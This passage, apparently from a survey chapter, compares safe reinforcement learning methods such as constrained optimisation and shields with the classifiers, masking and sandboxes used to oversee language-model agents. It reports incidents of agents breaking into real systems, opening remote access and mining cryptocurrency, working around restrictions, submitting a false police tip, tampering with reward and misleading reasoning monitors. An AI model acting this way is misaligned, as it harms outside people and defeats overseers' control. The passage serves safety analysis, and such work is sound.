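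Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half of the time. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Let β be 1 and the limit on average cost be −0.5, which allows the harmful answer at most a quarter of the time. Under the formula, the harmful answer is e^(2 − 2λ) times as likely as the refusal. At the limit this ratio is one third, so λ is about 1.55.

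In this example, λ is known before training, so a single run could use it as a fixed weight. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so λ would have to be estimated from samples, and errors in the estimate or in training could still make the model exceed the limit.

*Direct preference optimisation* trains a language model on ranked pairs of responses, using a similar formula and no separate reinforcement learning stage. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a cost constraint to this approach. SafeDPO (2025) also solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. Learning from fixed examples avoids trial and error during training, as offline learning does for robots, but somebody still has to collect and label the harmful responses.

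### Classifiers as shields

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a command, open a web page or use other software. A natural place for a shield is between the request and its execution.

Anthropic built such a check for its internal evaluations in August 2026. A *classifier*, a model that sorts its input into categories, checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A robot's shield also checks each action before the robot takes it, but usually substitutes a safe action and lets the episode continue. Ending the task is a safe fallback only if nothing dangerous is already under way.

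Other developers remove dangerous options beforehand. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports that a programming agent used a project's history to find the reference solution. The developers disabled the commands for reading the history and hid the files that contained it. Krasowski and colleagues call this *masking*, because the agent can no longer choose the action. The developers did this to prevent cheating, but the same technique can prevent harm.

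A classifier estimates from examples whether an action is dangerous, so it resembles the learned safety filters that had mixed results on Safety Gym. It has neither the environment model nor the safe set that a provable shield needs for its guarantee. It can miss a harmful action, or a series of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been running without their usual safeguards. The results for the three incidents that the company studied in depth were:

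| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers used with a released model | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions by coding agents | Would have blocked two |
| Offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Caught two |

These results are encouraging, but three incidents are very few, and the company built its new live monitors after learning of them. The offline monitors' failure is more revealing, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and misled them into treating the harm as unreal. A control barrier function has no comparable weakness, since it is computed from the robot's state, such as its distance from a wall, and not from a written explanation.

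An isolated computing environment, or *sandbox*, comes closer to a provable shield. If it has no connection to the outside, the agent cannot reach an outside computer whatever it does. Like the guarantee of a logic-based shield, this one holds only if the real environment matches the design. In these incidents it did not match, because the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open.

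Training with a classifier also creates a problem that robot shields largely avoid. Hamilton et al. and Krasowski et al. recommended penalising an agent each time its shield intervened. A language model penalised each time a classifier intervened might learn to hide dangerous actions from the classifier instead of no longer taking them. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier for its training environments so that it would not reward evasion.

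### Is exploration itself safe?

Ordinary chat training has little need for safe exploration. Dai and colleagues deliberately provoked harmful responses so that the cost model could learn from them, but users never received those responses. Crowdworkers had to read the responses to label them, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to reduce their stress. Otherwise, training was much like working in a simulator, where mistakes harm no one outside it.

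Agents that can run commands, however, can take unsafe actions during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that while ROME, an agent model, was training on Alibaba's cloud servers, the cloud service's firewall flagged a burst of security violations. The agent had opened a connection that gave an outside computer remote access, and had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either. The developers describe both as side effects of the agent's tool use during reinforcement learning.

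This is unsafe exploration in the original sense, because the agent did real harm while it was learning. It diverted computing power, raised costs and weakened the system's security. PPO-Lag could have discouraged these actions only if a cost function had covered them, and only after the agent had tried them. A shield that blocked outside connections could have prevented the remote access from the start, but it would not necessarily have stopped the agent from misusing hardware inside the system.

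Anthropic responded to the risk by pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning resumed once the modified classifier was in place, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier at the end of August 2026.

The company also searched about 481 million records of model activity, including training runs, for signs of internet access. It confirmed four incidents, all during evaluations, and found no others as severe. This suggests that severe incidents of this kind were rare in its training. But the search covered only one kind of danger, and it does not give a cost rate because it did not count smaller violations.

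OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the cases arose during training and evaluation of unreleased models and included misusing credentials and moving files online.

Bad exploration can also affect what a model does later. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating could earn reward. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. The experiment used far more faulty tasks than normal training would, but it shows that training can leave a model with harmful habits,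 which Safety Gym's cost rate does not measure.

### Incidents during evaluation

Like training, evaluations let an agent try actions whose results nobody has checked. In one set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

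Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

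In one case, a model that had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A hand-written cost function can have the same kind of gap, and a multiplier or filter that enforced only the written rules would not have prevented the false tip.

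Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less realistic. When the company recreated one of the earlier break-ins in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.
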